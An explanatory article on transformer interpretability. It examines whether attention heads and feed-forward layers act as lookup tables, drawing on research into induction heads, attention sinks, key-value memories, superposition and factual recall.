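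Larger transformers also contain the product W_U W_E, because a token's embedding stays in the residual stream until the unembedding. In these models, the product no longer matches the pair counts, because other parts of the model make many of the same predictions. According to Elhage and colleagues, it often covers pairs that general grammatical rules don't explain, such as "Barack Obama".

### Skip-trigrams and false associations

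Elhage and colleagues next studied models with a single layer of attention heads and no feed-forward layer. A head in such a model can link an earlier token, the current token and the next token. They call this a skip-trigram because any amount of text can come between the first two tokens. For example, if "Israel" occurred earlier and the current token is "K", a head raises the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

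The head's weights amount to two tables. The first lists how strongly the head attends from each possible current token to each possible earlier token. The second lists how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table would have 2.5 billion entries if written out in full, while a table with a separate entry for every combination of three tokens would have 125 trillion.

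Splitting the information in this way forces errors. Suppose one head learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its first table must link "in" and "at" to "keep", and its second must link "keep" to "mind" and "bay". The head's effect on a combination is roughly the product of the two entries,

f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b) · f_2(a, c)

with a for "keep", b for "in" or "at", and c for "mind" or "bay". Neither table records that "mind" belongs with "in". The head therefore also raises the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type. The table of pairs could partly correct this one by lowering "bay" after "in", but it would then lower "bay" after "in" in every other sentence as well.

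These errors follow directly from the way a head stores its associations. A strict lookup table could store "keep in mind" without affecting "keep in bay", so someone relying on that analogy would have no reason to expect them.

The one-layer models learned much copying. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly raised the score of whatever token they attended to. Some of these heads handled words that can be tokenised in more than one way. For example, "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" after an opening quotation mark. A head at "R" would attend back to an earlier "Ralph" token and predict "alph".

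### Attention as a soft dictionary

Programmers use the word "dictionary" for a store that returns the value saved under a given key, and the terms query, key and value suggest that attention does the same. For one head at one position, the formula is

softmax(qK^T / √d) V

where q is the query, the rows of K and V are the keys and values at the current and earlier positions, and d is the length of the query.

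For example, a head might attend to three positions whose values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (−10, 0). If d is 4 and the query's dot products with the three keys are 4, 2 and 0, dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows what the head returns for these scores and for two other sets.

| Scores | Shares of attention | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | (5.8, 2.4) |
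| 10, 5, 0 | 99.3%, 0.7%, 0.0% | (9.9, 0.1) |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | (0, 3.3) |

In the top row, the output is a blend that doesn't equal any of the three values. In the middle row, the best match is so much stronger than the others that the head returns almost exactly the first value, so a head can come close to a true lookup if training makes its matches strong enough. The bottom row is more of a problem for the analogy because nothing matches, yet the head still returns an average of all three values, where a dictionary would return nothing. The head does this because its shares must add up to one.

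For the same reason, a skip-trigram isn't a fixed entry. If the head attends strongly to another token in the text, less attention is left for "keep", and "mind" gets a smaller boost. If that other token also has a value close to zero, the association can almost disappear.

Attention also differs from a table of learned facts because its entries, the keys and values, are activations computed from the text. Training determines what counts as a match and what the head copies.

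### Induction heads

The best case for the dictionary analogy is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in two-layer models. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the score of B when A appears again. For example, if a story has already mentioned Mr Dursley, and the model splits his name into "Durs" and "ley", the head raises the score of "ley" the next time "Durs" appears.

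1. At the first mention, a head in an earlier layer copies information about "Durs" one position forward, into the vector at "ley".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its key at "ley" from this vector. The key mostly reflects the token before "ley" and hardly depends on "ley" itself.
3. When "Durs" comes up again, the induction head's query at that position matches the key at "ley".
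4. The head copies the value at "ley", which raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

These steps need two heads in sequence, so a standard one-layer model can't carry them out. GPT-2 seems to have a second method, in which the earlier head finds the previous "Durs" and copies its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by giving a model the same sequence of random tokens twice. During the repetition, an induction head attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's score. A table of n-gram counts from training would be useless because the sequence is new. In this test, the head behaves like a dictionary that starts empty and fills up as the model processes the prompt.

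Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which they define as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They compared the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens in 34 models at various stages of training. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to roughly 0.4, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models did not form induction heads and showed little of this increase.

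The models' errors changed as the mechanism predicts. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues mention that models might learn to combine heads across layers in general at this point in training, and induction heads would be only one result. They therefore changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position, which gives a single layer what it needs for induction. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than they had without the change. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing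 the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for their largest models, and they call their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models correlational.

Later work partly fills this gap. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off every induction head in three models while the models learned to predict artificial sequences from the prompt. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did far worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made little or no difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied why the heads take time to appear. In their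 minimal version of the task, with a modified transformer, the training time needed grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple it.

In-context learning can also mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as pairs of words and their opposites. Yin and Steinhardt argue in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) that performance on such prompts depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output carries information about which task to do. They treat these as distinct from induction heads, although the two are correlated. Olsson and colleagues measured loss across ordinary text, so this doesn't contradict their results on small models, but it makes induction heads less likely to explain everything people call in-context learning.

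### Copying words without copying tokens

Olsson and colleagues noticed that some induction heads did more than repeat tokens. One head in a 40-layer model also attended to the matching word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German, even though word order and the number of tokens differed. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for separate heads that do these two kinds of copying in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

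They used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They put the word after a sequence of random tokens and then repeated the random tokens. Just before the model was due to repeat "waxwing", they saved the output of one head and pasted it into a sequence where the word had not occurred. They then supplied "w" and measured the probability of "ax". If it rose, the head had carried information about more than the next token. For comparison, they ranked heads by how much they raised the probability of the next token in random sequences. The two rankings had few heads in common.

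The token heads and concept heads also attended to different parts of a word. When a model was about to repeat "windowpane", the token heads attended to "window", the next piece to be produced, while the concept heads attended to "ane", the last piece of the word. Other research has found that models represent the meaning of a whole word at its end.

Removing concept heads from Llama-2-7b made it worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing token heads had the reverse effect. When Feucht and colleagues removed the top 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it, writing "my comments on his lines" for "my comments to his lines" and leaving out "not without pleasure". After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a loop in a program as a shorter expression meant to do the same job. The effect of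 removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, the oldest of the four models.

Feucht and colleagues also copied the output of 80 concept heads from one translation prompt into another. The first prompt asked for the Italian translation of a Spanish word meaning "child", and the second asked for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. After the copying, the model answered the second prompt with the Chinese word for "child". When they instead copied the output of function-vector heads between translation prompts, the answer kept its meaning but changed language.

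The dictionary analogy still works for concept heads if both keys and values can be meanings. But it no longer predicts which token the model will write, because other heads supply the language and later layers turn the meaning into a word.

### Attention that carries almost nothing

Each position contributes its value vector multiplied by its share of the head's attention, so a head may take little information from the position it attends to most. A position with 90 per cent of the attention and a value of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while one with 10 per cent and a value of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long. Ferrando and colleagues describe measures that correct for this by multiplying each share by the length of the value.

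The correction matters because most heads in large models attend mainly to the first token, usually a marker that opens the text and has no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that gave the first token at least 80 per cent of their attention on average. The share was 46 per cent in Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent in the one with 70 billion and 78 per cent in the one with 405 billion.

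A sink lets a head output almost nothing when no token matches its query. Suppose the head in the table above has a fourth position with a score of 4 and a value of (0, 0). When the other three scores are 0, the sink receives 95 per cent of the attention and the output shrinks from (0, 3.3) to (0, 0.2). When the other scores are 10, 5 and 0, the sink receives only 0.2 per cent and the lookup works as before. Barbero and colleagues found a head of this type in Google's Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker, which has the shortest value vector.

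The first token is convenient for this because every later position can attend to it. Its content hardly matters. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models without an opening marker, the sink formed on whatever token came first. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) traces the sink in Llama-3-8B to three entries of the residual stream that are very large at the first token. Holding these three at ordinary values reduced the first token's share of attention from 67.5 to 4.9 per cent.

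Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they stop models from mixing information between positions too much. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further through the model if they had also removed the opening marker. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters, in which sinks barely formed with a context of 128 tokens but became common with longer contexts. In another model, trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the correct token got, on average, less than a hundredth of its former probability.

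This shows that the model had come to rely on its sink, but models can learn to do without one. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues multiplied the attention output by a gate that could be close to zero, depending on the query. Their models, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, had no attention sink. We would expect this if sinks mainly make up for attention having no other way to turn off its output.

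Some attention sinks may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the first token holds information about the whole input that affects what the model writes. Attention patterns alone can't show whether a sink does this, because a head that attends to the first token for information looks the same as one that attends to it to do nothing.

### Testing what a head contributes

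In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tell the two cases apart by changing the sink's value and measuring the effect on the model's final vectors. If the sink lets the head do nothing, zeroing its value should change very little, but giving it an ordinary value or blocking attention to it should be disruptive. If the sink passes on information, zeroing its value should matter. They found both types of sink in the same model. Their experiments used models that process images, so the proportions of each type may differ in language models.

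Different heads can also do the same task. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b could still copy lists of English words after they removed only its token heads or only its concept heads, because either set was enough. A safer test is therefore to remove all the suspected heads together and compare the result with removing the same number of random heads, as in the experiment on artificial sequences.

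*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post, describes a small transformer that learned to take an address and return the bit stored in that memory cell. Flipping the bit in the correct cell changed the answer about 99.5 per cent of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5 per cent of the time. By this test, the model was an almost perfect lookup table. The lookup was clearly visible in its attention when the memory was small, but with a larger memory, the final query's attention barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses.

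The author used activation patching to trace how the bit reached the output, pasting vectors from a normal run into one with the bit flipped, one layer and position at a time. The vectors that restored the original answer formed a path from the memory cell to the output across several layers. Two of the author's hypotheses turned out to be wrong, first that one layer refines a lookup that earlier layers began, and then that each head handles its own range of addresses.

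## Are the feed-forward layers tables of keys and values?

Attention heads look things up in the prompt. Feed-forward layers also have something like keys and values, but theirs are weights. If a transformer contains a table of what it learned in training, these layers are the obvious place to look, and they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what such a table would contain in a trained model.

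### The formula as a set of entries

Without its b terms, the feed-forward formula is W_2 σ(W_1 x). Call row i of W_1 the key k_i, and column i of W_2 the value v_i. Multiplying W_1 by x gives one number per neuron, the dot product x · k_i, which is large when x points the same way as the key. The function σ, here written f, bends each of these numbers separately. Multiplying by W_2 then adds up the values, each weighted by its neuron's number:

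FF(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

This is the attention formula with f in place of the softmax, so the neurons' numbers need not add up to one. If f sets negative numbers to zero and no key matches, the sum is zero. This is closer to the behavior of a strict table than to that of an attention head, which would still return a blend of values.

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons and receives x = (1, 2) at the end of "The Colosseum is in the city of". The last three columns show how much each value would add to the scores of three tokens after the unembedding.

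| Neuron | Pattern | Key | x · k | f(x · k) | "Italian" | "Rome" | "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text about Italy | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | ends with "the city of" | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | text about television | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | | | | | 6 | 8 | 6 |

"Rome" gets the highest score, although no neuron would predict it on its own. Neuron 1 would predict "Italian", and neuron 2 would predict "London". A neuron can also match the text more or less strongly. If the text were less clearly about Italy and the first neuron's number fell from 2 to 0.5, "London" would score 6 and "Rome" would score 5.

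### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 keys, one per neuron, for a total of 65,536. They picked ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each key, they ran every prefix of every training sentence (the first token, the first two tokens, and so on) through the model and collected the 25 prefixes that activated the key most.

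Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 texts. They labelled a pattern "shallow" if it concerned the wording, such as a shared last word, and "semantic" if it concerned the topic. Each key had one annotator.

The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the texts fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow. For example, one key in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, semantic patterns were more common. A key in layer 13 responded to texts that broke off in the middle of a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to texts about television programmes. Geva and colleagues checked the trend on 1,600 keys by deleting single tokens from the texts. Deleting the last token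 had a larger effect than deleting the first, but the effect of deleting the last token was smaller in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

These keys match much more loosely than the keys of a table. Most of the top texts for one key in layer 5 ended in "press", but some were about pressing a button in a video game and others about journalists.

### What the values predict

Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, to find which token scored highest. They compared this token with the one that came next in the text that most strongly activated the neuron's key. If a neuron were a table entry, the two tokens should usually match.

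In layers 1 to 10, the token favoured by a neuron's value almost never matched the token that came next. Agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5 per cent. A random guess from this model's vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would be right 0.0004 per cent of the time, so the values clearly carry some information about what follows. But even in the best layer, the tokens did not match for more than 96 per cent of the neurons. Agreement may be low in the lower layers partly because of the format mismatch that also limits the logit lens.

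A few neurons come close to being real table entries. One in layer 15 predicts "part", which was the next token in 92 per cent of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most, as in "owing in large part". Geva and colleagues found it among the 100 neurons whose values gave the most confident predictions. Only 46 of those 100 predicted the correct next token in at least one of their top 50 texts.

Geva and colleagues tested 4,000 texts that the model had not seen in training, and found that between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000 entries, were active at once. In every layer, for at least 68 per cent of the texts, the sum of the neurons' outputs favoured a token that none of the 4,096 neurons favoured individually. This finding limits the analogy most, and it means the made-up example with "Rome" is typical. When at least one neuron did favour the same token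 as the sum, that token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60 per cent of cases, and the text was shorter than five tokens in 43 per cent. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store the answers for very common patterns.

Even the token that the feed-forward layer's output ranks highest rarely becomes the prediction. When adding that output changed the top token of the residual stream, the new top token was usually a third token rather than the layer's.

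The entries aren't independent either. If 10 to 50 per cent of neurons are active on a typical text, an average neuron contributes to 10 to 50 per cent of all predictions, and overwriting its value would slightly change each of those.

By the same figure, an average neuron must be active on at least 10 million of the 100 million positions in the training text, but the student annotators saw only the 25 where it was most active. They may well have described correctly what activates each neuron most, but their results don't show what it responds to at the other positions.

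### Superposition

*From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a neuron that activates for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which a model stores features in overlapping directions.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are spread evenly around a circle:

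A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of the vector with a feature's direction, with negative results set to zero, gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. If only A is present, the vector is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative ones to zero makes the reading correct. If A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present, their vectors cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

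Whether this arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each is present in 1 per cent of texts, independently of the others, a feature that is present occurs alongside another only about 2 per cent of the time. If each is present in half of all texts, the figure is 75 per cent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were rarely present (sparse), the networks stored more than two of them. Very common features cause more collisions, so there is more benefit in giving them directions of their own.

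If each dimension is a neuron, the first neuron's value is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, and the second's is 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Neither neuron belongs to a single feature, so a researcher who examines one at a time will see it respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes such a network as a compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron stands for one concept. The key-value reading might suit that larger network well. In the actual network, an entry would be a combination of neurons, and each neuron would belong to many entries.

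Superposition is still a hypothesis about language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove it, since they could have other causes. They also note that methods designed to undo superposition can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### Neurons compared with learned features

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are meant to recover the larger network's entries. If superposition makes single neurons hard to understand, the features these methods learn should be much easier to interpret. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on five models, from one with 70 million parameters to Google's Gemma-2-9B. They used SAEBench, a set of tests other researchers designed for sparse autoencoders.

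The table gives four of the scores for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In sparse probing, a classifier detects a property such as sentiment from a few features. For automatic description, a language model summarizes a feature in words, then uses the summary to predict where the feature will be active. Absorption measures how far a method splits one simple concept, such as words starting with "S", across several features. A lower absorption score is better. The last test checks whether removing features can separate two properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession.

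| Test | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Untrained model's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Automatic description | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Absorption | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Separating properties | 0.041 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the learned features have only a limited advantage over neurons. When they kept just the ten most active neurons at each token, the neurons' score for automatic description rose to 0.772, nearly matching the autoencoder's. The autoencoder did clearly better at separating properties, though they found this test very unstable.

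The last column weakens the comparison because an untrained model's neurons, which can't have learned anything, score nearly as high as the trained ones on the first two tests. A test that gives random neurons 0.679 and trained ones 0.710 provides little evidence about whether the trained ones are meaningful entries.

One of the researchers also judged 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from, looking at the ten texts that activated each most. The researcher found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. In this sample, then, "nearly as interpretable" means that most neurons and most autoencoder features were not interpretable. Geva and colleagues' annotators found a pattern in every key, but they counted anything shared by three of 25 texts as a pattern.

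Researchers have also tested whether a small number of neurons is enough to produce a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "has" and "have" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They kept the neurons they estimated mattered most and set all others to their average activations. With about 200 neurons kept, the model preferred the correct verb almost as strongly as before. When they instead set those 200 to their averages, the preference nearly vanished. Circuits built from autoencoder features needed about as many parts. Neurons had looked far worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had used the numbers in the layer's output instead of the neurons' own activations. This is good causal evidence that neurons are useful units, at least for this grammatical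 task, but a choice that depends on 200 neurons is not much like looking up a single entry in a table.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features nearly duplicate single neurons, with almost the same key and value. In the late layers of most of the models they examined, these features accounted for around half or more of all feature activity. The remaining features varied more between training runs with different random starts.

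Shabalin and Piotrowski's other tests show limits to treating neurons as table entries. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but their scores dropped noticeably when the test also included weaker ones. This supports the caution about Geva and colleagues' 25 strongest texts. Shabalin and Piotrowski also took 1,500 two-word phrases, found the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each, and checked whether the text that activated each most strongly contained the phrase. It did in 75.6 per cent of cases for transcoder features and in close to none for neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1 per cent, as one would expect if a shortage of neurons forces each one to respond to several patterns. Ordinary neurons therefore mostly don't act as keys for specific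 short phrases, as the keys in a table of short token runs like DeepSeek's Engram do.

Geva and colleagues' model also had simpler neurons than most newer models, in which each neuron has two rows of weights, called "up" and "gate". The neuron applies a nonlinear function to the gate row's result and multiplies it by the up row's result, so its activation can be negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that at high activations such a neuron behaves like two table entries. One has the sum of the two rows as its key and the neuron's value vector, v, as its value. The other has their difference as its key and −v as its value.

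### Building the table on purpose

An ordinary feed-forward layer can't be an exact lookup table indexed by token because its input, the residual stream, mixes the current token with information attention has brought in from other tokens. In 2026, two groups changed the design so that a token's identity alone determines all or part of what the layer does.

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, made the more drastic change. In their design, developed at Apple, every feed-forward layer receives the token's original embedding x_0 instead of the residual stream:

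h_(l+1) = h_l + Attention(h_l) + FF_l(x_0)

Attention works as usual, but the output of each feed-forward layer now depends only on which token is at that position. After training, one can therefore compute that output once for every token in the vocabulary and throw the layer away. For the largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, this gives 128,256 rows for each of 24 layers. The table takes up 12.6 gigabytes and holds about five times as many numbers as the model had parameters.

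This is a strict lookup table, with exact keys. Once it is built, an engineer can overwrite one row without changing the others. The rows still reflect the weights that produced them. In the first layer, similar tokens, such as personal names or places, activate similar neurons. When Jaiswal and colleagues compressed the table to about half its size by exploiting what the rows have in common, perplexity rose only from 18.9 to 19.6.

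Replacing feed-forward layers with a table makes the model less accurate. The comparison below uses models trained on 50 billion tokens. "Active" parameter counts exclude the replaced layers.

| Model | Total parameters (millions) | Active parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 737 | 737 | 19.7 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 | 402 | 20.9 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 | 245 | 22.1 |
| Ordinary | 265 | 265 | 23.2 |

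At the same total size, the ordinary model is clearly better, and it also beats a MemoryLLM with 1.2 billion parameters. At roughly the same active size, MemoryLLM is better. In the 1.2-billion version, it also takes 14.4 milliseconds per token instead of 21.5. So feed-forward layers that ignore the context are better than none, but much of what these layers normally contribute depends on context.

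In one variant, three eighths of each layer's feed-forward parameters go back to operating on the residual stream, as in an ordinary model. This variant's perplexity is close to the ordinary model's, but it takes almost as long per token as that model does.

Jaiswal and colleagues also halved the strength of the table's output in a finished model. The score on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell by 70 per cent, while scores on tests they class as reasoning fell by at most 11 per cent. They take this as evidence that the table mainly serves recall. But some of the reasoning scores were too low to fall much further. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, the model got 52 per cent right with the table at full strength, barely better than guessing.

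Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replaced less. They started from the gated layer, in which the up and gate matrices both act on the residual stream, and swapped only the up part for a table. For a token t, the layer computes

y = W_down ( f(W_gate x) ⊙ U[t] )

where U[t] is the token's row in that layer's table and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The row proposes how strongly to use each value, and the gate, which still works on the residual stream, adjusts this to the context. Unless stated otherwise, they made the change in one layer out of three.

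In models with about 350 million active parameters, the smallest version of STEM raised average accuracy on eight tests from 49.7 to 50.9 per cent, with slightly less computation per token. The average was 54.2 with tables in half of the layers and 53.4 with tables in all layers but the first. Part of the gain may come from the added parameters, because the tables raised the total from 0.37 billion to between 1.14 and 3.25 billion. A mixture-of-experts model with 1.22 billion parameters, which also chose its experts by token, scored 50.6, almost as much as the smallest version of STEM. At a larger scale, STEM raised the average from 55.8 to 56.6, but two of the eight scores fell, and the total number of parameters grew from 1.5 to 6.75 billion.

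The most informative result for the analogy came when Sadhukhan and colleagues used the table to replace the gate instead of the up matrix. Accuracy fell to 49.1 per cent, below that of the ordinary model, even though the table was just as large. Engram also has a gate that depends on context. A feed-forward layer can apparently take numbers from a table indexed by token, as long as each one is scaled by a gate with access to the rest of the text.

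Because each row belongs to one token, Sadhukhan and colleagues could also swap rows. They gave the model the prompt "The capital of Spain is" but used the rows for "Germany" in place of those for "Spain" in every layer with a table. The most probable answer changed from "Madrid" to "Berlin". The swap changed which country those layers were processing but did not alter the model's association between Spain and Madrid.

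## Is a fact stored like an entry that can be looked up and edited?

Swapping rows in STEM left the link between Spain and Madrid unchanged, and that link must be somewhere in the model's weights. If single facts work like entries in a lookup table, researchers should be able to find the entry for a fact, and overwriting it should change only that fact.

### From the subject to the answer

The standard account of how a model recalls a fact comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied two models that are now old, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They describe recall in three steps.

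1. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token, "Music".
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last position.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position attend to the subject and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

To examine the first step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token and took the fifty highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In GPT-2, the share was about 4 per cent for the average of the subject's embeddings and rose to nearly 50 per cent in the upper layers. Setting the feed-forward outputs at this position to zero for ten consecutive early layers reduced the share by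 about 88 per cent. Doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

They found the order of the other two steps by blocking attention. Stopping the last position from attending to the subject in a group of neighbouring middle or upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt reduced the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the greatest effect in earlier layers.

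The attention output ranked the final answer first in at least one layer for 68 per cent of the prompts, and the feed-forward output did so for 31 per cent. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, so the heads were not simply copying that vector's top token.

The model seems to collect many facts about a subject and select one of them later, whereas a table of facts would have one row for each pair of subject and relation. Attention can't draw on later positions, so in "Beats Music is owned by", the first step, at "Beats Music", takes place before the model has any information about the relation. The attention heads that later select the fact also store some knowledge in their weights. In about 30 per cent of the cases where attention supplied the answer in GPT-2, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of a single head already linked one of the subject's tokens to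 the answer. In GPT-2, these links involved 150 different heads. The knowledge behind a single answer may therefore be stored in more than one place.

### Answers as sums

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked more closely at the last position. They mainly used the open model Pythia-2.8B, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each head, they calculated how much it directly raised the score of each possible answer and which prompt tokens this contribution came from. They found four kinds of contribution.

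- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, almost regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers at the last position also raise many countries, without favouring the correct one.

A subject head does much the same thing whatever the question. One such head raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". "Italy" gets the highest score because both the subject and the relation raise its score. Chughtai and colleagues compare this with a test for whether a number is divisible by six. The test adds 1 if the number is divisible by two, adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and subtracts 1.5. Six scores 0.5, four scores −0.5 and five scores −1.5. Only multiples of six score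 above zero, although neither part of the test checks for divisibility by six.

This account helps predict which wrong answers score highest. Chughtai and colleagues found that these include other facts about the subject and other possible answers to the question. A table with one row per fact gives no reason to expect either. But they used a small, handwritten set of facts, and their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

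### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out how the early feed-forward layers retrieve facts. They used Pythia 2.8B and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The model gave more than half of its probability to the correct sport for each athlete. The researchers chose sports because it is hard to guess someone's sport from their name, so the model has to memorise most of the answers.

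They first identified the necessary parts of the model. Attention in layers 0 and 1 (counting from zero) brings the first name to the position of the surname, where the vector becomes roughly the sum of one vector for "Michael" and one for "Jordan". Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport, and attention heads in later layers carry the sport to the last position. The researchers reduced the lookup to the two name vectors, these five feed-forward layers and a classifier they built from the weights of one later head. This much smaller system gave the correct sport for 86 per cent of the athletes.

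This is the strongest evidence that part of a transformer works as a lookup table of facts. The athlete's full name serves as the lookup key, and the text before it makes no difference. The entries are largely unrelated, since knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help identify George Brett's sport. The feed-forward layers also produced smaller outputs for combinations of first names and surnames that didn't match any athlete in the researchers' data than for known names.

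Looking up a name requires more than adding its parts. Suppose the score for basketball were a linear function of the sum of the two name vectors. Then the scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as those of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". If the first two scored highly, at least one of the invented names would too. The layers therefore need something that responds only when both names are present. A neuron could do this by computing

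max(0, M + J − 1)

where M is 1 if the first name is Michael and J is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone else.

Using one neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so Google DeepMind's researchers first hypothesized that each neuron responds to several athletes and each athlete activates a different combination of neurons. These neurons would take the name directly as input and output everything the model can recall about the person. The hypothesis failed all three tests that the researchers report in the third post of the series.

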